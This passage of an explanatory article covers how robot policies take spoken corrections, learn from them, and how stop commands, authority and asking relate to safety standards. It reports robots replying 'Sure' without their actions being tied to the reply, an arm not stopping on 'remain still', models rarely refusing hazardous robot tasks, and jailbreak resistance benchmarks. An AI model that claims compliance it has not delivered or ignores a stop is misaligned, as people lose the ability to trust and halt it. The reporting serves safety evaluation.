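When a person gave the commands instead, the robot succeeded in nearly 100% of trials on another set of tasks. The person had to wait at least two seconds between commands, so they couldn't drive the arm directly. But they could click on the camera image to specify a point, which nobody can do by speech alone. When Chen and colleagues limited the person to one kind of command, motion commands, which are easy to say, worked best overall. Points and paths worked better for unfamiliar objects.

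These policies interpret a motion command according to the scene. "Move left" usually makes an empty gripper move left and down towards an object, or a full one move left and up towards a container. A person can therefore leave out most of the details, but if there are two objects on the left, the robot may go to the wrong one.

This approach lets corrections fix more kinds of failure. In Kwon and colleagues' terms, the problem with the screw was a perception failure, which a push to the arm couldn't solve but a command with a point could. The approach depends on varied demonstrations, however. Chen and colleagues state that their method wouldn't easily work with LIBERO's data because its demonstrations are too similar.

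### Learning what to say, and when to say nothing

Another way to handle a policy's odd reactions to language is to test which sentences work. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) trained a small VLM to give new sentences to an unchanged π0.5 during a task. They started with descriptions of the robot's movements, generated 16 alternative sequences of sentences for each task, and ran the robot with each sequence. They then trained the VLM on the sequences that worked best.

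Using a trained VLM to rewrite π0.5's instructions raised success from 56.7% to 93.3% on a physical arm sorting two cubes into baskets. In one test, a person took the green cube out of the blue basket and put it back on the table. With the original instruction, π0.5 picked up the cube but put it in the wrong basket. The VLM received new images throughout the task and generated the instruction to put the green block in the blue bin, which π0.5 then did. In simulation, changing the instruction during the task gave 75.0% success, compared with 71.3% for a single rewrite at the start.

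New sentences sometimes lowered the robot's success rate. In a microwave task, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time with a paraphrased instruction, but only 46.7% when the VLM steered it. Jeong and colleagues therefore trained a second component to predict, from the opening image and the instruction, how much steering would help. If the prediction is below a threshold q, the robot keeps its original instruction.

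To set q, they collected cases in which steering had lowered the success rate, and chose a value that about 90% of the predictions for those cases fell below. If new cases resemble the collected ones, then

P(ψ ≥ q | steering is harmful) ≤ 0.1

where ψ is the predicted improvement. In cases where steering would do harm, the share in which the system steered anyway fell from 38.9% to 9.3% in simulation, and from 61.1% to 2.2% on the physical arm. Success on the paraphrased microwave task rose to 70.0%. This is a way of reducing β, the share of successes that a correction breaks, and a similar check might have prevented some of the damage in the mug task.

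Some failures could not be corrected with words. Of 13 new combinations of familiar actions in simulation, seven stayed at 0% success with every method the researchers tried, including further training of π0.5 itself.

### Why YAY Robot's corrections worked

Live speech raised YAY Robot's success rates by 15 to 50 percentage points, whereas Park and colleagues found that corrections were worse than saying nothing. The results differ mostly because the low-level policies had different training. Shi and colleagues trained YAY Robot's policies on recorded corrections, while most of the policies that Park and colleagues tested had learned from one task instruction per demonstration.

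The inputs also differed. YAY Robot's low-level policy receives only the correction, a short phrase like those in its training data. Park and colleagues added the correction to the task instruction, producing a longer input that was probably not in the original models' training data.

Their retrained models had also learned from segment instructions, but still gained little. Those instructions described movements in existing demonstrations, most of which presumably went well. YAY Robot's data included corrections for the robot's own mistakes, so its policy could learn both which way left is and how far to move left when a gripper has just missed a pen. The person correcting YAY Robot could also watch the result and speak again, while each rerun in SIMPLER had a single correction, chosen before the robot moved.

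Some of YAY Robot's gains may have come from the pause, but a pause doesn't easily explain the effect of commands like "clean the bottom", which sent the sponge to a part of the plate that the robot had missed. Missing that area was closer to a gap in the plan than to a misjudged distance, and a spoken correction could fix it because the low-level policy had already learned to wipe there on command.

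The limits found with CorrectVLA therefore apply to its method, not to speech in general. A push to the arm can correct a distance, a low-level policy trained on corrections can also repeat or redirect a skill, and a high-level policy like Hi Robot's can change the target when someone says "that's not trash". All three still require a robot that can perform the skill. π0.5 folded shirts well until the researchers moved the robot's base. After that, it completed at most one step, and one sentence could not restore the other steps.

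## What do robots learn from corrections afterwards?

A person who has just talked a robot through packing a bag may have to repeat the same corrections for the next one. CorrectVLA, for example, leaves its policy unchanged, and Hi Robot takes an allergy into account only while the sentence mentioning it remains in its input. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* that a robot that follows corrections without learning from them will repeat its errors and need constant correction.

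After a correction, a robot can retain nothing, or it can learn in one of three ways. It can learn to choose better commands, so that its high-level policy issues "move to the left" when nobody is there to say it. It can learn a better movement, so that it makes the grasp correctly the first time. Or it can retain a preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Speech provides good training data for choosing commands, but much less for learning movements.

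### How YAY Robot learns to correct itself

YAY Robot learns to choose better commands. Whenever a person overrides the high-level policy, the system saves the person's words with the recent camera images, including those from the two seconds before the intervention. Shi and colleagues later train the high-level policy on these examples without changing the low-level policy's weights. The corrections contain no new movements for the low-level policy to imitate, because nobody teleoperates the arms.

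This approach adapts an older technique called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which addresses a weakness of imitation learning. Good demonstrations contain few examples of what to do after a robot's own mistakes. Once the gripper is in the wrong place, the cameras may show a scene unlike any in the data, and the next movement is likely to be worse. DAgger collects examples from exactly these situations:

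1. The robot works with its current policy.
2. An expert goes through the situations it reached and labels each with the right action.
3. The policy trains on the new examples together with the original data, and the cycle repeats.

People find it hard to label recordings with the right actions when those actions are movements. According to Liu and colleagues, human motor control depends on immediate feedback, which someone labelling a recording doesn't have. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, the person instead decides when to take over and controls the robot directly. Shi and colleagues apply this variant to the high-level policy, whose actions are sentences. Their robot's two arms need 14 joint positions at every moment, but a person who sees the gripper miss a pen only has to say "move to the left".

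After n rounds of corrections, the training data are

Dₙ = D ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

where D is the original dataset and Cᵢ holds the corrections from round i. Each round starts from the previous high-level policy and uses the same loss as before, −log P(c\*), with the person's words as the correct command c\*.

The robot described earlier missed the marker pen until a person said "move to the left". The saved example pairs images of the gripper beside the pen with the person's words. If the high-level policy originally gave those words a probability of 2% in this situation, the loss is about 3.9. If training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to about 0.5, and "move to the left" becomes the most likely command. The next time the gripper ends up beside a pen, the high-level policy issues the command itself, and the low-level policy responds as it did to the person.

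The robot has learned to recover from the miss without help, but not to avoid it, since "pick up the sharpie" still produces the same movement. If the images from the two seconds before the intervention are also labeled with the person's words, the command may come early enough to stop the gripper from closing on nothing.

Shi and colleagues saw several recoveries of this kind after fine-tuning. The robot opened its gripper wider before retrying a grasp, and wiggled an object that had caught on the bag. When cleaning plates, it more often chose commands for the left, right and bottom of the plate, and wiped more of the surface.

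The high-level policy had already trained on such commands but rarely used them before. One likely reason is that it always selects the single most probable command, and the original bag-packing data contained many different corrections, each uncommon. If "pick up the sharpie" has a probability of 30% and ten different corrections have 7% each, some correction is probably needed, but the policy will still select "pick up the sharpie".

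### How much the fine-tuning helped

The table compares the gains from live correction with the gains that remained after fine-tuning, when the robot worked alone. Both are in percentage points over the original policy, and each range covers the stages of one task.

| Task | Rounds | Saved correction segments | Share of original segments | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
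| Bag packing | 3 | 2,028 | 4.9% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix | 3 | 292 | 4.2% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Plate cleaning | 2 | 348 | 10.8% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 20 points across stages on their project page. In bag packing and plate cleaning, the robot kept most of the benefit of having a person present. In the trail mix task, it kept roughly half, possibly because that task had the fewest saved corrections.

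These datasets are small compared with the original demonstrations but large for a household to collect. If each segment is one correction, a family that gave ten a day would need about a month to gather the trail mix data and nearly seven months for the bag-packing data.

The paper's introduction describes the result as an increase "from 15% to 45%". As with the similar figure for live corrections, these are the smallest and largest gains, not success rates before and after training. Even a true rise from 15% to 45% would be inconclusive with 20 trials of each version. The robot would have succeeded 3 times before training and 9 times after, and a difference at least that extreme would occur about 8% of the time if the training had no effect (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.08).

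Some of the actual comparisons are weaker than that. In the trail mix task, a gain of 15 to 20 percentage points is three or four more successes in 20 trials, which gives a p-value of at least 0.3 at every stage. The result for packing all three items in the bag is stronger, because the original policy never succeeded. A gain of 20 points there would be four successes to none (p ≈ 0.11), and a gain of 45 points would be nine to none (p ≈ 0.001).

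Success rose at every stage of all three tasks, and in bag packing it rose with each round of corrections. This overall pattern is more convincing than the result for any single stage, though the stages aren't independent, since the same 20 trials were used to measure all of them. Shi and colleagues also didn't compare the fine-tuned policy with one trained for longer on only the original data, so a small part of the gain may have come from the extra training.

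### Learning a new task from coaching

Physical Intelligence used much the same method with π0.7 in 2026. Ai and colleagues used the instructions from several rounds of coaching on the air-fryer task to train a high-level policy. With this policy choosing the steps, the robot did the task on its own much better than before, without additional teleoperation.

The new high-level policy is itself a fine-tuned π0.7. Ai and colleagues give it the camera images, the task and the past instructions. Seeing past instructions had made YAY Robot repeat itself, but π0.7 can use them to keep track of a sequence like opening the air fryer, loading it and closing it.

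Coaching taught the robot which steps to take and in what order, but the movements came from earlier training. The researchers searched their own data for air fryers and found only two relevant recordings, both of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset made with a different arm. π0.7 could combine these with other skills and with what it had learned from the web.

An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, also learned from experts' commands, but the company used the word "coaching" differently for π\*0.6, the model between π0.5 and π0.7. There it meant that an expert teleoperator takes over when the robot makes a mistake and demonstrates the recovery, which gives the policy new movements to imitate. But the expert has to choose the right moment to intervene and then drive the robot well.

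### Corrections as small movements

Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *RT-H*, trained a robot on corrections much closer to individual movements. Their model first predicts a short phrase such as "move arm forward", then uses the phrase, the task and the image to predict a movement. Software derived more than 2,500 of these phrases from the robot's recorded motion, so nobody had to write them. If the robot made a mistake, a person could replace the current phrase using a keyboard or microphone.

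The researchers collected 30 episodes with corrections for each of eight tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios. They discarded the failed episodes and trained the model only to predict better phrases. Its average success rate rose from 40% to 63%. For comparison, they trained RT-2, which predicts movements directly, on 30 episodes per task in which a person had taken over with a virtual-reality controller. RT-2's success rate fell from 25% to 13%.

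Each version had 80 trials, so RT-H's improvement is unlikely to be luck (p < 0.01), but RT-2's decline might be (p ≈ 0.07). Belkhale and colleagues suggest that RT-2 declined because the teleoperated movements differed too much from those in its original data, and because 30 episodes and a single round of correction were too few. The experiment suggests that a small number of corrections helps more when the robot only has to learn which phrase to choose, but it doesn't show that speech is generally better than teleoperation for training a robot.

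A third version of the model, which also trained on the movements the robot made while following the corrections, improved by only 9 points. Those movements came from the robot's own policy, so imitating them reinforced its flaws. For instance, the arm now barely moved after grasping the jar's lid. This is a good reason to freeze the low-level policy, as YAY Robot does, when the only new information is what somebody said.

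RT-H succeeded nearly every time when a person corrected it live, so its main weakness was in choosing the phrases. YAY Robot still failed often when a person chose its commands, so training it to choose better commands can fix less.

### Turning a sentence into a better movement

To improve the movement itself, the robot needs an example of what its arm should have done. OLAF, a system Liu and colleagues built in 2023, creates this example from a user's sentence. In one case, a robot was supposed to pick up a can of tomato sauce but moved to the right. The user pressed a stop button and typed that it should move to the left.

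To allow for the user's reaction time, OLAF treats the robot's movements in the last second or two before the stop as wrong and replaces them. GPT-4 receives the user's sentence, the positions of the robot and the objects, and a list of small movements, such as a step left or a turn of the wrist. It picks the movement that best fits the sentence. OLAF adds this movement to what the robot did at each moment of that period, then retrains the policy on the altered recording and the original demonstrations.

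In one prompt from the paper, the robot is at (21, 3, 90), a metal nut is at (−11, 13, 83), and the user has written "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." GPT-4 has to choose one of eight movements. The nut is 32 units away along the first axis, 10 along the second and 7 along the third, so the sensible choice is a step of −20 along the first axis.

The retrained policy learns to make the altered movement when its cameras show a similar scene. It doesn't learn "move to the left" as a general rule, which would be useless when the can is on the right. If the retraining works, the robot avoids the mistake, whereas YAY Robot learns to recover from it.

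Liu and colleagues tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 robot runs per task. A computer science student with no robotics experience wrote the corrections. The table gives average success rates over the four tasks.

| How the robot's runs entered the training data | Average success |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.0% |
| Altered by GPT-4 without the user's words | 55.4% |
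| Altered using a short correction, such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57.4% |
| Altered using a detailed correction that included a direction | 63.8% |

The full gain was 17.8 points, but more than half of it came without the user's words. GPT-4 could often pick a better movement based only on when the person had stopped the robot and where everything was. Short corrections added just two points and detailed ones added eight, so the words helped mainly when the user worked out which way the arm should go.

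The robot learned more when a person took over by hand. Training on data that included these physical corrections, without GPT-4, gave an average success rate of about 81%. Adding OLAF's altered movements raised it to 86%. Those movements added less than a percentage point to the best existing method for learning from physical corrections, which already gives little weight to the moments just before each intervention.

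On a physical arm, Liu and colleagues tested only the combination of words and physical corrections. Compared with physical corrections alone, the combination raised success from 12 to 25 of 34 trials on one task and from 18 to 24 on another. The second difference could easily be due to chance.

A newer model than GPT-4 would probably choose better movements. But OLAF also needs the exact position of every relevant object, which came from the simulator or from software that recognized particular objects. It also uses a single altered movement for the whole period before the stop. That may be enough to steer an arm towards a can, but it can't represent a complicated recovery such as untangling a sponge from a bag.

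Newer policies have less need to rewrite bad movements. π0.7 trains on some recordings of failures, with labels for the robot's speed, the quality of its work and whether it was making a mistake. An operator can then ask for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. But the labels for mistakes and quality come from annotators, not from what a user said during the task. Some of the policies described earlier also improve their movements without learning from anyone's words, by training on their own successful switches between tasks.

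### Turning a remark into a preference

The easiest way to retain a request such as "no tomatoes" is to save the sentence and give it to a language model the next time. Liu and colleagues note that this is common, but it works badly for "move to the left", whose meaning depends on the scene. The language model also has to interpret the old remark again for each new task.

FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), instead changes how the robot scores its possible movements. The score for a path τ is

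R(τ) = θ₁φ₁(τ) + θ₂φ₂(τ) + …

where each φ is a measurable feature of the path, such as how close it passes to a laptop, and each θ is the weight that the user gives to that feature. The robot takes the path with the highest score. If nothing in the formula measures the distance to the laptop, no choice of weights will keep the coffee away from it.

When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model edits the list of features in three steps:

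1. *Add*: it writes code for a new feature that measures the distance to the laptop.
2. *Generalize*: it works out the broader purpose of the remark and extends the feature to other electronics, such as a phone.
3. *Mask*: it removes features that don't matter, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations, giving the highest values to those that best explain the paths people chose.

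Suppose a direct path is 0.8 metres long and spends two seconds near a laptop, while a detour is 1.0 metre long and stays clear of it. If the robot scores paths only by length, with a weight of −1, the direct path scores −0.8 and the detour −1.0, so the robot takes the direct path. Adding a second feature for seconds spent near electronics, with a weight of −0.5, lowers the direct path's score to −1.8 and leaves the detour's at −1.0. The robot now takes the detour, and it will do the same tomorrow if a phone is on the table instead of the laptop.

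In seven simple simulated situations, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. When GPT-4o rewrote the whole list at once, without the three steps, it scored between 0.64 and 0.99. In a simulation of an arm carrying coffee, a candle or a bowling ball, FLEX usually learned the preference after one or two corrections and kept it through a series of five. The other methods got worse as corrections accumulated.

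Twelve people then typed their own corrections to the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. However, the researchers assigned the preferences and showed participants the path the robot was supposed to take. The study therefore tested whether people could explain a preference they were given, but not whether FLEX could learn one of their own.

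Another limitation of FLEX is that it uses words only to choose features. It ignores what a phrase like "Stay even further away from the laptop" indicates about how much the distance matters. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining speech with physical corrections. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm up and away from a laptop. The push alone doesn't show whether the arm was too low or too close to the laptop. If the person also says "careful with the laptop", a language model can identify the relevant feature and estimate which way its weight should change.

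QuickLAP treats the remark as uncertain evidence about what the person wants and combines it with the evidence from the push. It calculates the new weights with a formula fast enough to use during the task. In simulated manipulation and driving, it reduced the error in the learned preferences by over 70% compared with using physical corrections alone or combining the two by a simpler rule.

*Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning* (2024) describes an earlier system that learned preferences from remarks comparing one movement with another. It learned faster this way than by asking people which of two movements they preferred, and most users liked this way better.

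### When a correction applies too widely

"No tomatoes" might apply to one sandwich, to all of one person's sandwiches or, if somebody in the house has a severe allergy, to everyone's. A robot that remembers this correction has to find out how far it applies, or it will over-generalize and follow it where the person didn't intend.

Each example in YAY Robot's training data has images and a command but no record of who was speaking or why. If someone says "I want less" as the robot scoops M&M's, training therefore makes that command more likely whenever a similar scoop appears, including when the robot is filling another person's bag.

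Users who disagree create a further problem. Suppose ten people see similar scoops, and six say "I want more" while four say "I want less". If p is the probability that the policy gives to "I want more", and these are the only two commands, the total loss is

L = −6 log p − 4 log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.6. Because YAY Robot always picks the most probable command, all ten people will get more M&M's. Collecting a thousand more corrections in the same proportions wouldn't change this. The policy would need to know whose bag it was filling.

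Robots can over-generalize movements too. After training on corrections, RT-H did worse at only one of its eight tasks, putting a packet of oatmeal in a bowl. It usually grasped the packet but then got stuck repeating "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this correction was slightly too common in the data, and suggest following it with "move arm up" in later corrections. The push that rescued some attempts to put a mug in a microwave but spoiled others carries the same risk, because a robot that learned it permanently would keep spoiling some attempts.

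FLEX deliberately broadens corrections, which works when the user means what most people would mean. Someone protecting a laptop from coffee probably wants to protect a phone as well. But a person who dislikes raw tomatoes may be happy to eat ketchup, and a language model could easily assume otherwise. The paper acknowledges that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences and suggests building a model of each user. FLEX also generalizes only from one object to others. It has no step for deciding whether a preference should last until tomorrow or apply to another member of the household.

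A correction may also be mistaken from the start. A robot that saved people's objections to correct behaviour, like those to the coffee-making robot, would learn to do worse. RT-H provides some protection by discarding episodes that failed, but this filter wouldn't catch an unnecessary correction in an episode that succeeded. It also can't identify mistaken corrections about preferences, since a sandwich counts as a success with or without tomatoes.

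A bad correction is easier to undo in FLEX than in YAY Robot. FLEX keeps a list of features, so an engineer could delete the one for electronics. YAY Robot's corrections become part of the high-level policy's weights, where nobody can pick out a single remark. The engineer would have to delete the saved example and retrain the policy, or collect enough examples of the opposite correction to outweigh it.

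## How much control do spoken corrections give over deployed robots?

Long before robots could interpret open-ended speech, people could control them through a menu of preset commands, a stop button or remote driving. How much control speech adds depends on which of these methods is the baseline.

| Control | What a person can change | What the person needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Anything the engineers listed | Knowledge of the menu | It has no entry for an unexpected condition |
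| Stop button | Whether the robot moves | A button within reach | It doesn't specify what to do next |
| Teleoperation | Every movement | Equipment, practice and constant attention | It usually occupies one person per robot |
| Open-ended speech | The task, its conditions and sometimes the movement | Words that the policies can interpret | The robot may misinterpret or ignore them |

### What speech adds

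Speech lets people make requests that nobody anticipated. If there are 12 objects on a table, a person might want the robot to clear any of 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. That is too many to list in a menu, but the person can specify one by saying "all the yellowish things." Shi and colleagues included a request like this in the tests where Hi Robot followed instructions far better than a VLA without a high-level policy. A menu is still better for a few common commands that have to work every time.

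Speech can also change a task without restarting it. In Hi Robot, a user extended a shopping trip by saying "I also want some Kitkat", whereas a stop button would have ended the trip.

The evidence that untrained people can correct robots this way is weaker. The people whose live spoken corrections helped YAY Robot had no robotics background, but operators from the same group had recorded its training data. Still, saying "move to the left" takes less practice than teleoperating two arms.

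A two-level system can also show a supervisor its intermediate commands if they are in words. Someone who reads "pick up plastic bowl" on a screen can object before the gripper reaches the bowl. Figure's *Helix* describes a two-level model for the company's humanoid robots in which the slower level, running seven to nine times a second, passes the faster one a vector instead of a sentence. The two levels train together, so the vector can carry details that a short command would omit, but a supervisor can't read it.

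### Why a spoken "stop" isn't an emergency stop

A "stop" command that goes through a learned policy may not stop the robot. In *DERAIL*, the arm kept moving after the instruction "remain still", even though its training had included that instruction.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires much more. The stop must be available at all times, override every other function and need only a single human action. It must either cut power to the motors immediately (stop category 0) or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power (category 1). The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the stop device by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

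The standard also requires the control system behind the button to have a minimum reliability of performance level c. Under a companion standard, ISO 13849-1, this means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours.

Tests of spoken stops are far too small to show anything comparable. The wheelchair-mounted arm described earlier halted in all 20 trials. After n successes and no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

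p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is 14% for 20 trials. It would take about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a rate below one in a thousand. Even that would be a rate per command, which isn't directly comparable with a rate per hour.

Speech recognition of the kind these robots use doesn't meet ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, and more trials wouldn't change that. The standard describes devices that people press, pull or step on, such as palm-sized buttons, ropes and pedals. Software could keep a robot stopped after a spoken command, but it couldn't guarantee that the microphone would pick up the word over a television or that an injured person could say it.

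The standards for particular kinds of robot don't change this. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482:2014 covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. Both call for emergency stops and for protective stops, which a safety sensor can trigger automatically.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from January 2027, requires most machinery to have emergency stop devices that people can see, identify and reach quickly. These must back up other protective measures, not replace them. The regulation permits speech as an additional control. People must be able to correct machinery with "self-evolving behaviour" at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machinery must also respond to people appropriately, for example in words, and communicate what it is going to do.

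It isn't clear whether a robot whose weights stay fixed after sale counts as self-evolving. The regulation also excludes many household appliances, which fall under other product safety rules, so it may not cover some home robots.

Cutting the power is also risky, because an arm may drop what it is holding and a humanoid will probably fall over. ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a neural network, trained on human motion, that keeps the robot stable even when it is standing still and replaces 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

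Some robots also stop when a person comes close. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots halts a humanoid when somebody is nearby and restarts it once the area is clear. Because the restart is automatic, the feature would not qualify as an emergency stop, although protective stops may restart automatically in some conditions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that an earlier version of the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

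Saying "stop" is still useful when the stop button is across the room, especially if the command bypasses the learned policy, as it does on the wheelchair-mounted arm.

### What "Sure" shows

A robot's spoken reply can make a correction seem more successful than it was. In Hi Robot, the high-level policy produces replies such as "Sure, I won't put cheese on it" but doesn't pass them to the low-level policy that moves the arm. The person may hear such a reply before the arm has done anything.

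The reply isn't a reliable guide to later commands either. Each synthetic conversation in the training data only had to fit the operator's next skill, and training never checked whether the robot would do what it said.

Suppose a robot complies with 80% of corrections. It says "Sure" in 98% of the cases where it will comply and in 95% of those where it won't. Then

P(complies | "Sure") = (0.8 × 0.98) / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.805

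so the reply has raised the person's confidence from 80% to only 80.5%. Now suppose the robot instead waits, checks its cameras and says "The bowl is back on the table". If it says this in 90% of the cases where the bowl is there and 20% of those where it isn't, the probability rises to about 95%.

This kind of confirmation is only as reliable as the model's judgment of progress from video. Hansen and Xu tested this by dividing tasks into five levels of completion, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 assigned video frames to the right level 57.4% of the time. It was better at finding important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 24 centimetres in that time.

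A robot's readable commands, like its spoken replies, may not match what it does. A screen may show "pick up the bowl on the cabinet" while the low-level policy continues towards the stove. If the robot stores only its commands, anyone investigating an accident will see the correct command but not what the arm did, so the log also needs to include the arm's movements.

### Whose voice counts

Hi Robot's high-level policy receives camera images and words, but no information about who spoke. "Leave it alone" produces the same text whether it comes from the robot's owner, a visitor or a film playing in the next room.

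Testing a robot's model can't determine whose instructions the robot should follow. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that model tests don't establish what a specific robot is authorized to do at a specific site. A care home, for example, may want to let residents ask a robot for a drink but not for medicine. Someone has to write that rule and decide who can change it.

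When people give a robot conflicting instructions, the simplest rule is to follow whoever spoke last. This lets a child cancel a parent's instruction, and two people who keep contradicting each other could make the robot carry a bowl back and forth. If the robot always follows its owner instead, it may ignore a visitor who is the only one who can see that it is about to hit something.

A better rule would depend on what the person is asking for. Anyone could make the robot stop or be more careful, but only certain people could restart it, remove a restriction or give it a new task. Emergency stop buttons work similarly, since anyone can press one but restarting takes a deliberate reset. But this rule would also let any passer-by interrupt the work. In a few jobs, such as supporting a patient who is standing up, stopping suddenly could also do harm, so the robot would need a safe way to finish.

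The rule doesn't settle disputes between people with equal authority. If one person says "throw it away" and another says "keep it", the robot should keep it for now and ask, because wrongly keeping something is easier to reverse than wrongly throwing it away. If two people ask for different sandwiches, the robot should make both, since it can satisfy both requests.

Recognizing voices could help a robot apply such rules, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard for anything dangerous, since people can record and imitate voices. A robot could require a code or a physical key before it removes a safety restriction.

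The person controlling a robot may not be in the room. When 1X opened orders for its household robot NEO in October 2025, it offered remote help from its staff with chores the robot couldn't yet do alone. A household would want its own "stop" to override anything a remote operator does.

### When a robot should ask or refuse

Asking a question costs time, and so does acting on a misunderstanding. A robot should ask when

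pC > c

where p is the probability that it has misunderstood, C is the cost of the resulting mistake and c is the cost of asking. If there is a 10% chance of a mistake that would take five minutes to clean up, the expected cost of acting is 30 seconds, so a ten-second question is worthwhile. If the mistake would take 20 seconds to fix, the robot should just act. This assumes that the arm can safely wait for the answer.

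Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests related abilities, measuring whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

An earlier benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, gave models a particular robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it could lift with one arm. *ARC* reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated such limits at least 30% of the time when it also had to reason about images and physics. Much stronger models have since replaced these models, and Parada says Gemini Robotics ER 2 follows safety constraints better than any of the company's previous robotics models.

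However, newer models don't reliably refuse dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a September 2026 benchmark in which researchers repeatedly asked GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a model called MolmoAct2 to perform five hazardous tasks with real robot arms. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were divided evenly, each model was given each task 20 times, so that model refused that task every time and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.

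People may also disguise a harmful request as a routine one. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) describes a new open-source test for this. Google DeepMind reported a resistance rate of 99.5% for a model called Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. The company described Argon as a simulation engine that helped it develop its latest robotics model, so the higher figure may not apply to a robot at work. Even small failure rates matter when someone can keep trying. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have about a 10% chance of getting past a model with a 99.5% resistance rate at least once.

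Physical limits on speed and force are more dependable than refusals because they apply however the model interprets a request. A robot should also stop when asked, even if the request seems mistaken. People sometimes object to correct behaviour, but an unnecessary stop usually delays the task by only a few seconds.

### What makers offered in late 2026

Much of what companies have published about talking to their robots is description or demonstration. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page says that users can redirect Gemini Robotics 2 "without using technical language" and that the robot can explain its approach while it acts. The page gives no success rate for either.

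The system has the parts it would need to take spoken corrections. Like Hi Robot, it has two levels. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a VLM, plans the steps and communicates with people, while a VLA moves the robot. Developers can stream audio directly into the VLM, which can reason about the next step while the robot keeps moving. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports a context window of up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of text, sound or image), which should be enough to retain a condition mentioned earlier, such as an allergy. None of this shows how often the VLA obeys when a command changes in the middle of a reach.

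Figure, which makes humanoid robots and plans to put them in homes, advertises an improved audio system for "voice reasoning" in its third-generation robot, Figure 03. The Decoder's *Figure AI claims its Figure 03 robot can wash dishes, clean floors* reports that users can assign tasks or ask questions by voice. This is less control than being able to correct a task already under way. The original Helix could in principle react quickly, since its slower level takes in the latest language command at every update, about every 0.11 to 0.14 seconds. But the tests Figure described covered picking up unfamiliar objects and two robots cooperating, not corrections.

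The company's best-known recent demonstration had no corrections. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a robot running Helix 02 that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions without human intervention. If every action had the same independent chance of success, that chance would need to be 98.9% for the robot to complete half of its attempts. At 96%, it would complete only 8%. A single successful run is impressive, but it doesn't show how often an owner would have to step in.

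In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA yet. EconoTimes reports that in a factory proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz, the VLA controlled a humanoid's arms and hands while a reasoning model tracked the workflow. Google DeepMind's published success rate for the pick-and-pack operations was 96%. If every failure needed a person, somebody would have to intervene about once in 25 operations. The 96% rate is for repetitive work and doesn't measure how well the robot takes corrections.

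Physical Intelligence has published more about corrections themselves, including Hi Robot's recorded exchanges and the coaching of π0.7. These are research results.

Open-ended voice control has reached at least one household product, the Matic robot vacuum. It is much simpler than a humanoid, and a misunderstood command does less damage than it would with a robot that has arms. Davis (2026), in *Matic's Robot Vacuum Will See (and Hear) You Now*, tested an August 2026 update to the vacuum. After saying "Hey Matic", owners can ask it to vacuum one room and then mop another, or point at the floor and say "clean this". Google's Gemini processes these commands on cloud servers. After a few days of testing, Davis thought only the person-following feature still needed work, because the robot lost track when someone rounded a corner.

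Cloud processing is another reason to keep a physical button, since an internet failure could disable spoken commands. Google DeepMind offers a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, but as of July 2026 only early-access partners could use its VLAs. The company also tells prospective testers that they are responsible for using its models safely.

The most useful number for a buyer would be how many interventions a task needs, but research gives only rough guidance. In tests by Lynch and colleagues, arranging blocks took an average of 15 instructions, but the robot did no planning of its own. User studies have also been small. The LILAC and FLEX studies had twelve participants each, and neither followed people who lived or worked with a robot for weeks, long enough to learn its habits and perhaps stop watching it closely.

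### A test for buyers and regulators

A buyer or regulator could learn more from interrupting a robot than from watching it work. The robot should already do the test tasks reliably, and each scene should allow at least two reasonable actions, so that the words make a difference. The test could go as follows:

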